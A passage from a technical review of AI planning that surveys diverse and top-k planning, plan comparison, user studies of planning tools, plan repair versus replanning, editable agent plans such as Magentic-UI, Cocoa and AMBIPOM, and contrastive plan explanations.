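| Sampling the Pareto front | Each plan is the best one for some set of weights, if the planner finds optimal plans | Some good compromises never appear |

**Top-k planning** finds the $k$ plans with the lowest cost. In a common method, the planner finds a plan, rewrites the problem so that this plan no longer solves it, and repeats. The SymK planner uses symbolic search, which processes large groups of states together. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) calls SymK the state of the art.

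A related approach, top-quality planning, returns every plan up to a given cost. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes variants that treat certain plans as equivalent, such as plans with the same actions in a different order. That would reduce the 216 versions of each route to one. Sometimes the order of particular actions matters, and *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) defines a variant that ignores order except among those actions.

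**Diverse planning** means finding $k$ plans, each at least a distance $d$ from every other. Nguyen and colleagues got the best results by searching for one plan at a time and requiring each to be far enough from those already found, although an unlucky early plan can make it impossible to complete the set. On the hardest of six logistics problems, this method took about three minutes per plan when distance was measured by comparing the plans' actions. Generating different plans at random, with no minimum distance, took 102 minutes per plan and usually produced less varied sets. These times were measured on a Pentium 4, so only their ratio is still informative.

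The planner finds fewer plans when they must differ more from one another. On the same problem, it found eight plans at a minimum action distance of 0.01, two at 0.2, and only one at 0.3.

A planner can also increase the distance between plans in useless ways. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted a local-search planner to the task, one plan in a pair sometimes had many more actions than the other, and those extra actions supplied most of the distance. For example, a van's plan would count as different if it just added a second trip round the block. They therefore required each plan to contribute a minimum share of the distance.

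A cost limit gives further protection. *Polyscene* (2026) defines the problem as finding at most $k$ plans, all within a cost limit, whose diversity score is as high as possible or above a threshold. Many planners first generate a large number of plans and then select a varied subset, as *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes. This fails if the first step produces only copies, as it would with the first 200 delivery plans. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) therefore considers diversity during the search and provides a framework for describing which differences count. According to *Polyscene*, the resulting planner forbids the behaviour of every plan it finds, so a plan that behaves the same way can't enter the set.

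**Sampling the Pareto front** needs more information, because someone has to name the criteria. The planner picks several sets of weights, finds the best plan for each, and discards duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks with seven plans, five of which are on the Pareto front. With weight $w$ on time and $1-w$ on cost, and low totals being better, the results are:

| Time | Cost | Best plan when |
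|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | $w$ is above 0.77 |
| 6 | 22 | Never |
| 7 | 15 | $w$ is between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 10 | 12 | Never |
| 12 | 5 | $w$ is below 0.67 |

Two of the five plans can't appear under any weights. The plan in the middle of the table appears over only about a tenth of the range of weights, so a sample of ten random weights will miss it about one time in three.

Nguyen and colleagues judge a set of plans by assuming the user picks the best one, then averaging its score over all the weights the user might have. Their improved method starts from three sampled weights and adds plans that lower this average, since lower scores are better. When all weights were equally likely, it beat plain sampling on 37 of 60 problems and tied on six. Even plain sampling beat the diverse planner on 56 of the 60, but the comparison favored sampling because the scoring assumed a user who cares only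 about time and cost, and the diverse planner had no information about either.

### Comparing plans by features instead of steps

Once the planner has a set, the user has to see how its members differ. Myers addressed this in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, a paper for the 2005 workshop that Ferguson and colleagues organised. A metatheory is a layer of labels on top of the domain model, and Myers's version has three kinds:

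- Task features name types of activity, such as reconnaissance or refuelling.
- Template features rate a method of doing a task as low, medium or high on qualities such as speed or risk.
- Roles say in what capacity the plan uses a person, vehicle or place, for example as the assault force or the landing site.

A program collects these labels from each plan and lists the differences. Myers tested it on nine plans for rescuing hostages. One of them, "medium-plan-b", runs to 50 lines even with the timing left out, and few people could compare it with another plan by reading both. The program's comparison with "medium-plan-a" includes these differences:

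| | Medium-plan-a | Medium-plan-b |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Yes | No |
| Suppression of enemy air defences | No | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | Satellite | Ground team |
| Assault force | Orange units only | Green and orange units |
| Force fatigue | High | Medium |
| Preparation of landing zone | Medium | Low |

The colours stand for units with different skills. A commander can see from the table that the first plan tires the troops more and does nothing about air defences, and can then consider whether this matters.

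Myers also turned the labels into a distance by averaging the differences in activities, ratings and roles. These two plans are 0.31 apart. Plans that their developer had written as variants of each other were 0.08 to 0.15 apart, and the most distant pair were 0.58 apart. The developer took no part in the research on comparing plans, so these results are fair evidence that the distance reflects differences people would recognise.

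The method averages each rating over the whole plan, so it can rate a plan with cheap reconnaissance and an expensive rescue as "medium" cost, which hides the difference between them. As with the two vans, it also reports a swap between two green teams with identical capabilities as a difference. Myers suggests measuring how similar the teams are. Someone also has to write the metatheory, which for this domain meant defining 12 task features, 13 template features and more than 75 roles. Myers reports no experiment on whether the summaries helped users understand plans better.

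### Weasel: alternatives for military analysts

At the same workshop, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder (2005) presented a user evaluation of Weasel, a tool they developed to help intelligence analysts work out what an enemy might do. The analyst enters assumptions about the enemy's mission, units and habits, and Weasel lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits these assumptions. Hayes and colleagues had noticed that even experts overlooked relevant possibilities, partly because they had to keep all the constraints in mind while thinking through the options.

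Eighteen members of the US armed forces took part, five of them experts with at least six years' experience. Each wrote sets of possible enemy arrangements for three scenarios. Weasel listed eight arrangements for a difficult scenario and two for an easy one. For the remaining scenario it listed four, but this set was deliberately flawed and left out every case in which the enemy covered all the approaches.

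Each participant used a different method for each scenario:

- **A:** write a set by hand, then see Weasel's set and choose one or the other.
- **B:** write a set by hand, then see Weasel's and revise.
- **C:** see Weasel's set first, then write one.

Two evaluators scored the sets from 1 to 10 and agreed closely, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. Scores were significantly higher with Weasel's help than without it (p = 0.018). The 13 less experienced participants improved significantly (p = 0.0002). The five experts did not (p = 0.251), but with so few of them the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. Experts scored higher than the others when working by hand, but with Weasel the gap was no longer significant.

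The flawed set didn't lower the average score, but it misled some people. Only one participant made the same omission when working by hand. More did with Weasel, although the paper gives the number as three in one sentence and five in the next. Three of those five were experts, so experience didn't reliably prevent the mistake.

### Does it help to plan first?

Hayes and colleagues describe an experiment in which P. J. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) studied a program that proposed fuel-saving routes for airliners. The program helped on average, but some users accepted needlessly risky routes. Users did this less often when they explored the problem before seeing the program's answer.

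Hayes and colleagues found no such effect, but they had too few cases to show a difference in either direction. Five people repeated Weasel's omission, and four of them had written their own sets first. Two of the three methods had people plan first, so about 12 of the 18 participants should have done so in the flawed scenario. The omission was therefore repeated by roughly four of the 12 people who planned first and one of the six who didn't.

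The two programs also failed in different ways. A pilot who has already thought about the weather may notice that a proposed route goes too close to a storm. In the flawed Weasel scenario, a whole family of arrangements was missing, and nothing in the four reasonable ones shown indicated this. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a single risky solution may be more dangerous than an incomplete set. They may be right, but the gap in an incomplete set seems harder to notice.

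### One option, three or nine

P. J. Smith and colleagues also suspected that showing several solutions at once would reduce the influence of a bad one, but didn't test it. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 48 people and an AI data-analysis agent. The task wasn't planning, but the agent had to make a series of choices that the user hadn't specified, as a planner often does.

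One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Expert analysts had devised nine defensible ways to answer it from the same data, and the results ranged from negative to positive. Participants estimated the effect, saw either one analysis or several, and then estimated it again. Those who saw only one analysis were always shown the one with the highest or lowest result.

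People who saw several analyses weighted the extreme result 0.28 lower on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent about 138 seconds longer on the task and found it more demanding. A single analysis from the middle of the range would have misled people much less, so the benefit of seeing several would have been smaller. But a user who sees only one result can't tell where in the range it lies.

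Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. This is a good reason for the program to supply them.

Whether to show three analyses or nine is less clear. Nine seemed to reduce reliance on extreme results slightly more than three did and to require slightly more effort, but the data were also consistent with no difference or the reverse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider a small sample a promising compromise. Their sample of three showed the full range because it contained the lowest, middle and highest results. Three nearly identical results would presumably have helped much less.

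More options also give people more ways to confirm what they already think. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their beliefs, and others settled on the middle one or searched for the single correct one.

### Recommending a default

Some participants wanted the agent to mark the analysis it recommended while still showing the others. Users of *Morae* (2025), an agent that operates a computer's interface and pauses when several options arise, wanted something similar, and one wanted to know how confident the agent was about each option. All ten users preferred Morae to two other agents, although it took longer.

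A recommendation would save time when the differences between plans are unimportant. But people might look only at the recommended option, which would bring back the problem that the alternatives were meant to solve. Neither study compared sets with and without a recommendation. The Weasel experiment varied whether people saw the set before or after writing their own plans, but not the order of plans within the set. A cautious designer could show the differences first and the recommendation afterwards, but that advice is based on a guess about how people will behave.

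### Plans that the request rules out

Even a varied set of plans can leave out the one a user would like best, because the planner searches only among plans that meet the stated conditions. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with travel and shopping requests. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily accept 3.3 if the meals cost less than $30. A planner that keeps to the 3.8 minimum would not show that option.

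They used a simulated user with hidden preferences, so that they could calculate which plans the user would accept. Language-model agents could ask this user questions or show plans, up to ten times in total, and then revise the conditions. A separate planner searched for a plan under the revised conditions. For the travel requests, the results with one such planner were:

| Conditions given to the planner | Share of acceptable plans allowed | Planner's choice accepted |
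|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.8% | 12% |
| No preferences at all | 100% | 8% |
| Revision by the agent that allowed most acceptable plans | 31.6% | 44% |
| Request plus one correct trade-off | 53.8% | 55% |

The shares give less weight to plans the user would only just accept or reject. Dropping every preference made things worse, because the planner had to find a good plan among a huge number of bad ones. Adding a single trade-off made the planner more than four times as likely to succeed.

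The agents mostly asked questions, but when Zhang and colleagues limited agents to one kind of interaction, showing plans worked better than asking. For the same number of user responses, agents that showed plans scored higher on a combined measure of how well the conditions matched the acceptable plans. The difference was 9.7 points out of 100 with one model and 11.2 with another.

This supports Smith's view that scientists learn what they want by looking at draft plans, but two features of the design favour that result. The simulated user answered questions without giving numbers or thresholds, so an agent could never learn directly that 3.3 was good enough. The researchers also kept only requests that had a worthwhile hidden trade-off, and had added attributes to the options to create such trade-offs. The experiment therefore can't show how often real requests exclude better plans. In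 a check with 20 people, most made the same choice as the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios and the group split evenly in the other, so people would at least accept the trade-offs.

A planner can include a near miss among the alternatives, meaning a plan that narrowly fails a requirement but is better in another way. If a dispatcher has asked for medicine to reach a clinic by 9:20, the planner could show a 50-minute round that meets the deadline beside a 35-minute round labelled "reaches the clinic five minutes late, saves 15 minutes". This lets a dispatcher who chose 9:20 as a round figure consider a plan they would otherwise never have seen, while one who meant it strictly can dismiss that plan at a glance.

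## How can a user correct part of a plan?

A user who has picked a plan may still want to change one step, and other steps may depend on it. Suppose the dispatcher has chosen the 35-minute round, which visits the school, the clinic and then the bookshop. The road from the school to the clinic closes, so the dispatcher replaces that 15-minute drive with a 25-minute detour. The van now reaches the bookshop at 9:45 instead of 9:35. If the bookshop shuts at 9:40 for stocktaking, the van arrives too late for that stop, even though the dispatcher changed only the drive to the clinic.

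### What depends on a step

The round has six actions. Some rely on others directly, and some only through a chain:

| Action | Relies directly on | Number of later actions that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the school | Nothing | 5 |
| 2. Hand over the school's parcel | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Drive from school to clinic | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Hand over the clinic's parcel | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Drive from clinic to bookshop | 3 | 1 |
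| 6. Hand over the bookshop's parcel | 5 | 0 |

When the road closes, action 3 fails, and the dispatcher has to recheck it and the three actions that rely on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula for the average case. If $n$ is the number of actions and $R$ is the number of pairs in which one action relies on the other, a failure at a random action means rechecking this many actions on average:

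$$1 + \frac{R}{n}$$

Here $R$ is 9 and $n$ is 6, so the average is 2.5. If three vans made one delivery each, $R$ would fall to 3 and the average to 1.5. If each of the six actions relied on all the earlier ones, the average would be 3.5. Plans with independent branches are therefore easier to correct.

An action that needs rechecking may still work. For example, the detour still brings the van to the clinic, so the handover there can go ahead ten minutes late. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the damage.

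### Replanning, repairing and freezing

Suppose the bookshop stays open after all. The dispatcher can have the planner start again, or repair the old plan by replacing only what no longer works. The dispatcher can also freeze part of the plan, so that the planner cannot change it, and let the planner rework the rest.

| Method | New round | Driving time | Original actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
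| Replan from scratch | School, bookshop, clinic | 40 min | 4 of 6 |
| Repair | School, clinic by the detour, bookshop | 45 min | 5 of 6 |
| Freeze the bookshop as the last stop | School, clinic by the detour, bookshop | 45 min | 5 of 6 |

Plan stability is the share of a plan that stays the same when another part changes. It is 67% for the fresh plan and 83% for the other two. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) introduced the term and measured it by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. By that count, the repaired plan differs from the original by 2 actions and the fresh plan by 4.

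Freezing protects whatever the user cares about most, but it can rule out every good plan. If the bookshop does shut at 9:40, no round that ends there arrives in time, although the fresh 40-minute round reaches it at 9:30. The dispatcher would have to notice that the freeze caused the late arrival.

Fox and colleagues compared replanning with a repair method based on local search. According to Tewari's summary of one set of their delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66%. Fox and colleagues also found that repair could be faster. But Nebel and Koehler had proved in 1995 that reusing a plan is computationally no easier than planning from scratch in the worst case, and that changing the plan as little as possible can be harder.

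A count of shared actions also leaves out promises made to people. Suppose the dispatcher has told the bookseller to expect the van by 9:35. The fresh plan keeps this promise, while the repaired plan, which is more similar to the original, breaks it. *The Metrics Matter!* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) therefore distinguishes replanning that stays similar to the old plan from replanning that respects commitments.

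### When is a worse plan worth keeping?

The repaired round takes five minutes longer than the fresh one but makes fewer changes. Tewari weighs these against each other by putting a price on each change, to cover things like phoning customers or getting a manager's approval again. When the fresh plan would otherwise be better, the repair is still worth choosing if the price per change is at least

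$$\sigma^* = \frac{\text{quality lost by repairing} + \text{cost of repairing} - \text{cost of replanning}}{\text{extra changes that replanning makes}}$$

If computing either plan takes no time, this is 5 minutes divided by 2 extra changes, or 2.5 minutes per change. A dispatcher who needs a three-minute phone call for every change should keep the repaired plan.

In Tewari's model, the best policy is to repair shallow damage, replan after deep damage, and abandon the goal if even a fresh plan isn't worth the effort. As planning takes less effort, the disruption caused by changes becomes the only reason to keep an old plan. This seems right for language-model agents, which can write a new plan in seconds but can't make the user read it any faster. The model is theoretical, and Tewari did not fit it to data.

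*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice on 2026 models by making flights, hotels or attractions in travel itineraries unavailable. Of 500 cases with one disruption, 375 had a solution, and in the rest the agent was supposed to report that none existed. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three disruptions at once.

They compared three methods. In the first, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary without consulting the old one. The second was IPyHOPPER, one of the methods examined in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). It arranges the plan as a tree of tasks and subtasks, replaces the task that contains the failed action, and moves up to a larger task if that doesn't work. In the third, a language model added, replaced or deleted individual items. These are the results with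 Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model where one was needed:

| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local edits by a language model | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

The figures for the share of the plan kept cover only successful repairs. With one disruption, hierarchical repair was clearly the better choice for a traveller who had already booked, since it succeeded as often as replanning and changed one item instead of six or seven. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded a little more often, and hierarchical repair reached its five-minute time limit in 12 of the 200 cases, although it usually took about two seconds.

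Replanning had low stability partly because the solver wasn't instructed to stay close to the old itinerary. A planner can search widely and still prefer plans similar to the current one, as MAPGEN does with minimal perturbation. The three methods also differed in their feedback and search limits, so Yuan and colleagues don't attribute the differences in results to the approaches themselves.

### Editable plans in Magentic-UI and Cocoa

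In those experiments a program decided what to change, whereas agents with editable plans let the user decide. In *Magentic-UI*, each time the user edits the plan or sends a written request, the agent produces an updated plan for the user to review again. The user can also pause the agent during the task and adjust the remaining steps.

Microsoft researchers watched 12 people use the agent for an hour each. Participants rated its usability 74.58 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire. Seven edited plans before execution to add their own preferences. Changes during execution worked less reliably. One participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there.

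The researchers also tested the agent on 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations, using a second language model to simulate the user. Without the simulated user, the agent, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, completed 30.3% of the questions. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, and 42.6% with one that ran on a stronger model. These gains don't show how much plan editing helps, because the simulated user also answered requests for help and sometimes gave the final answer itself.

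Cocoa, a document editor for researchers, lets users go back in the way those four participants wanted. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) modelled its plans on computational notebooks, in which a programmer can run, change and rerun one block of code at a time. Users can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, and can correct a step's output before the next step uses it. If a literature search misses an important paper, the user can add it to the results and continue.

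In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window with the same underlying agent. They edited about a third of the 86 steps they completed. On a five-point scale, they gave Cocoa a median of 4 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat. In sessions of about 25 minutes per system, the two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in the usefulness of their results.

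Many participants ran the plan one step at a time, which let them catch an error before it spread. One pointed out that correcting an early step after running the whole plan would mean rerunning every later step. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own projects for a week and valued being able to divide the work explicitly. Because the chat window showed no plan, the comparison can't separate the benefit of editing steps from the benefit of seeing them or correcting their output.

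### AMBIPOM's three axes

Magentic-UI and Cocoa present the plan as a list, which hides the dependencies between steps. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, Zeyu He and colleagues describe AMBIPOM, a system that shows these dependencies in an editable graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. An arrow between two boxes means that one uses the other's output.

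The researchers classify corrections along three axes:

- **Mode** is how the user expresses the correction. A structural correction changes the graph directly, and a semantic one tells the language model in words what to change.
- **Scope** is how much of the plan the correction covers. A global correction applies to the whole plan, and a targeted one applies to a part the user has selected.
- **Level** is the size of the operation. Low-level edits add, delete or change one box or arrow, while high-level ones combine several such edits, for example to merge two boxes or split one.

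Suppose a plan for finding the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books has a single box that looks up all the chapter counts. The user can draw a new box for each book, or select the original box and have the language model split it. The user can also write the instruction "look up each book separately" for the selected box or for the whole plan.

When a user gives a targeted instruction, the language model receives only the selected boxes and the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan. It must leave those connections unchanged. The researchers withheld the rest of the plan because irrelevant details could lead the model to break the required format.

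### Thirteen people correcting plans

To test whether the newer kinds of correction help, the researchers had 13 people use two versions of the system. The basic version offered only low-level manual edits and instructions about the whole plan. The full version added targeted instructions, merging and splitting. Each participant answered four questions with each version, starting from a plan that could contain errors. About half used the full version first.

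| | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan quality, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per question | 8.2 min | 8.3 min |
| Mental effort of editing the graph, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Operations per question | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The full version made graph editing feel easier, but the results were slightly worse, although the researchers had expected it to produce better plans. The gap in correct answers was four questions out of 52, which could easily be chance, so the study gives no good reason to think the extra tools improve or harm plans.

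Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early to see where it failed. Both groups typically made broad changes with a written instruction, edited the details by hand and ran the plan again. One participant compared instructions about the whole plan to rolling dice. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method, but people still used it when they knew exactly what they wanted.

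Of the 178 instructions participants wrote, 169 prescribed a fix, such as splitting a particular box, while the other nine described what was wrong and left the fix to the language model. Users were therefore doing most of the diagnosis themselves. That works well if the diagnosis is right, but a model told only to split a box is unlikely to detect that the real fault lies elsewhere.

Participants checked answers less as sessions went on. Early on, they often recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results. In the second half of the sessions, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, they began to accept answers that looked plausible. The researchers attributed this to fatigue. They gave no counts, but the decline is striking because the participants had said they usually verify what language models tell them.

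The researchers also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but the first figure is for trust in the accuracy of information from language models in general, and the second is for trust in automatic merging and splitting. People could hold both opinions at once without having changed their minds.

All participants worked at one industrial research laboratory and used language models at least daily. People with less experience might find the graph harder to read, or might check less from the start. The questions were also short and artificial, and nobody else was relying on the plans, so participants had little reason to care about stability.

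### What goes wrong in a partial rewrite

A separate benchmark tested how well the language model carries out corrections. The researchers damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to produce 1,150 broken ones. For example, they removed a step and wrote an instruction to add it back. GPT-4o then revised each plan.

When the model revised only a selected part of the plan, every step outside that part stayed the same. This was a small gain in stability, because when the model rewrote the whole plan, 97% to 100% of those steps still stayed the same, depending on the type of correction.

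The loss in accuracy was much larger. For 50 mathematics problems, each damaged in five ways, the researchers ran the revised plans and checked the answers:

| Correction needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten, whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
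| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

The difference comes almost entirely from adding steps and merging parallel ones. A question from the user study shows how this can happen. Tom buys a trading card for $30,000 and pays $10,000 to have it graded, after which its value rises by 210% of the purchase price. His profit is $53,000. Suppose the plan leaves out the step that adds up his costs, and its last step subtracts only the purchase price, which gives $63,000. The user selects the last step and asks for a new step before it to total the costs. The language model isn't given the grading fee, because the fee isn't one of the inputs to the selected step, so the new step may count only the purchase price.

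Showing the model the whole plan would reveal the fee. In the benchmark, showing the whole plan closed more than a third of the gap in average accuracy. But the model still had to keep the existing connections, so it couldn't use a number calculated elsewhere in the plan unless the selected part already received it.

Allowing the connections to change lowered average accuracy to 18.7% when the model received only the selected part, and to 50.6% when it also received the whole plan. A revised part may require an input that no other step supplies, or stop producing an output that a later step needs.

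Automatic checks catch few of these errors. AMBIPOM rejects a revised part if its inputs and outputs don't match the rest of the plan, but it did so in only 28 of the 1,150 targeted revisions. Most of the wrong plans had matching inputs and outputs but calculated the wrong thing.

The researchers also had the model write a list of small edits for the program to apply to the original plan. This method gives the user a record of every change, and it worked well for changing a description or an agent. Longer lists often went wrong because each edit had to fit the plan as the previous edits had left it. The program couldn't apply 53 of the 250 lists. Of the 197 plans it could edit, 55.3% gave the right answer. The figure is about 44% if the failed lists count as wrong.

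The benchmark used artificially damaged plans, so the researchers also collected 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced by itself. With GPT-5.4 simulating the user, feedback on the whole plan led to correct answers for about 20 of the 51, while targeted feedback did so for only one. In this test, the simulated user also had to find the faulty part, and the faults were often spread across the plan.

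The accuracy figures are likely to be out of date because GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer models also make fewer mistakes to begin with. On the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini wrote five. But even a much better model couldn't use the missing grading fee, because the program doesn't give it that number.

### Choosing between an edit, a local instruction and a rewrite

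A manual edit suits a small change whose consequences the user can see, such as swapping one hotel for another on the same dates. In the AMBIPOM study, participants using the basic version rated how well each method matched their intentions, giving manual edits 6.4 out of 7 and written instructions 5.6. After a manual edit, the user has to check the steps that depend on the change, and a program can help by highlighting them.

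A local instruction works when the correction needs nothing new from the rest of the plan. Rewording a step or merging two consecutive ones usually meets this condition. Adding a step often doesn't, so designers should at least let the language model see the whole plan in that case.

Having the whole plan rewritten is safer if the correction changes how the parts fit together, or if the user can't tell where the fault is. Users may avoid this for fear of losing the parts they like. In the travel experiment, full replanning kept only 57% to 65% of an itinerary, but that planner never consulted the old itinerary. AMBIPOM's language model started from the old plan with a precise instruction, and it changed almost nothing beyond what was asked. A user who wants a rewrite should therefore supply the existing plan and say what must stay.

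After a rewrite, any step could have changed, and a tired user is unlikely to reread them all. One AMBIPOM participant asked for a visual comparison of the old and new plans. This would show the user which steps had changed, but it wouldn't reveal an unchanged step that no longer works, such as a delivery to a bookshop that has already shut.

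## How can a planner explain why it chose one plan over another?

Before correcting a plan, a user may want to know why the planner chose it. Suppose the dispatcher asks why the original 35-minute round, which visits the school, the clinic and then the bookshop, doesn't start with the clinic. The clinic-first route is what researchers call a foil, the alternative the user has in mind. An answer to "why this plan and not that one?" is called a contrastive explanation.

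The same question can have several foils. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. Similarly, "Why does the van go to the school first?" might mean "rather than to the clinic" or "rather than to the bookshop".

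### Planning again with the user's alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by running the planner again:

1. Turn the question into a constraint, such as "the van visits the clinic first".
2. Add the constraint to the problem and find a new plan.
3. Show the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted.
4. Let the user accept one of them or ask another question about either.

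The comparison tells the dispatcher that going to the clinic first would deliver the medicine five minutes sooner but add 15 minutes of driving.

When a user asks "why not?" and the planner replans with the constraint this implies, the new plan may be better than the original. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems and gave a planner three minutes for each. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans because they steered the search away from poor options. The median delay was less than four seconds on every problem. A planner that always finds the best plan could not improve this way, since adding a constraint only removes plans.

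The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 problems. Krarup and colleagues had excluded provably unsolvable problems, so some of these 86 may have had solutions that the planner missed. An interface should therefore distinguish problems proven unsolvable from those for which the planner found no plan in three minutes.

The researchers showed plans to 15 participants and collected 168 questions to find out what people ask. About 90% fitted one of seven contrastive types, such as "Why is this action used here, and not that one?" The largest group, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a particular action. The researchers took these to mean "why was it included rather than left out?", but participants may sometimes have had a different alternative in mind.

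In a second study, 20 people used the method to understand a plan for two warehouse robots. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw only the two plans. The median rating across statements about the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The significance test seems to have counted every answer separately, which makes the difference look more certain than a sample of 20 people justifies.

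Some participants also wanted to know the logic behind an action. A comparison of plans shows how well the alternative would perform, but the user still has to work out which roads or rules cause the difference.

### The truck in reserve

Turning the question into a constraint can go wrong. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) gives an example in which two packages, two trucks and two drivers are at place A. One package must go to B and the other to C. The planner sends a truck to each, and both finish after 62 units of time.

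The user would prefer to keep one truck in reserve. The interface has no way to say this, but it lets the user replace an action with another that is possible at that moment. The user therefore replaces "load package 1 into truck 2" with "load package 1 into truck 1", where package 2 is also going. Borgo and colleagues compare four ways of building a plan around this suggestion:

| Method | Trucks used | Finishing time |
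|---|---|---|
| Plan from the start and include the action at any time | 2 | 62 |
| Plan from the start and include the action within a time window | 2 | 62 |
| Keep the old plan up to the action, then plan the rest | 1 | 104 |
| Plan what follows the action, then plan a new beginning | 1 | 104 |

When the planner starts again, it swaps the packages. Package 1 goes into truck 1 as requested, package 2 goes into truck 2, and both trucks leave. The time window makes no difference, because the swap fits inside it.

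Keeping the old plan up to the suggested action preserves the situation the user was looking at, in which package 2 is already assigned to truck 1. The program also has to stop the planner from undoing the action. Otherwise, the planner might unload the package and return to the old plan. The result shows that keeping a truck in reserve would delay the finish by 42 units.

This method also keeps earlier steps that no longer serve a purpose. In a variant of the problem, one driver starts far from the trucks, while the other is already there and could do the whole job. The new plan still has the first driver walk for 60 units to reach the trucks. It finishes at 186, so the user would greatly overestimate the delay caused by keeping a truck back.

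Planning a new beginning solves this. The program first plans from the suggested action to the goals and lists what this part of the plan requires. It then finds a new way to meet those requirements. In the resulting plan, the nearby driver takes both packages, and the plan finishes at 104. However, the new beginning may not lead to the situation in which the user made the suggestion, so the action can again lose its intended meaning.

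The difficulty arises because a single loading action expresses the user's wish poorly. If the user could add the constraint "truck 2 stays at A", the planner could start from scratch without swapping the packages. A user of Krarup and colleagues' system could get close to this by forbidding truck 2's trip to B and then, after seeing the next plan, its trip to C. In the warehouse study, people with the full system each asked roughly five questions.

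### Correcting the user's model

Replanning shows what follows from the planner's domain model. But a plan may look wrong because the user believes something different about the world. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that the explanation should then correct the user's beliefs, which they call model reconciliation.

Let $M^R$ be the planner's model and $M^H$ the user's. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let $C^*_M$ be the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. The planner's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in $M^R$ but not in $M^H$. The smallest complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections $E$ for which

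$$C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}$$

A planner can explain its choice by correcting the user's model of the problem. Each correction must make the user's model match the planner's on one point. Once the user accepts all the corrections, no other plan looks better to them than the one the planner chose.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. To carry a block across a room, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. The user doesn't know about any of this and wonders why the robot tucks. If every action costs 1, the possible corrections have these effects:

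| What the user learns | Cheapest plan in the user's model | The robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | One action too long |
| Tucking also lowers the body | Pick up, move, put down | One action too long |
| Moving requires a lowered body | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Unworkable |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Optimal |

One correction is enough, so the robot need only explain that it has to tuck its arm before moving.

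Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method by randomly deleting parts of standard domain models to create the user's model. With ten deletions, the smallest explanation contained one to three corrections. Finding it can be slow because the program may have to test many combinations and solve a planning problem for each. On one problem with stacked blocks, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

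### Convincing but incomplete

An explanation that satisfies the user may no longer do so once they learn more about the robot. Suppose the user has accepted that the robot must tuck its arm, and later learns that it must also lower its body. If the user doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body, they will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, so the original plan will look unworkable again.

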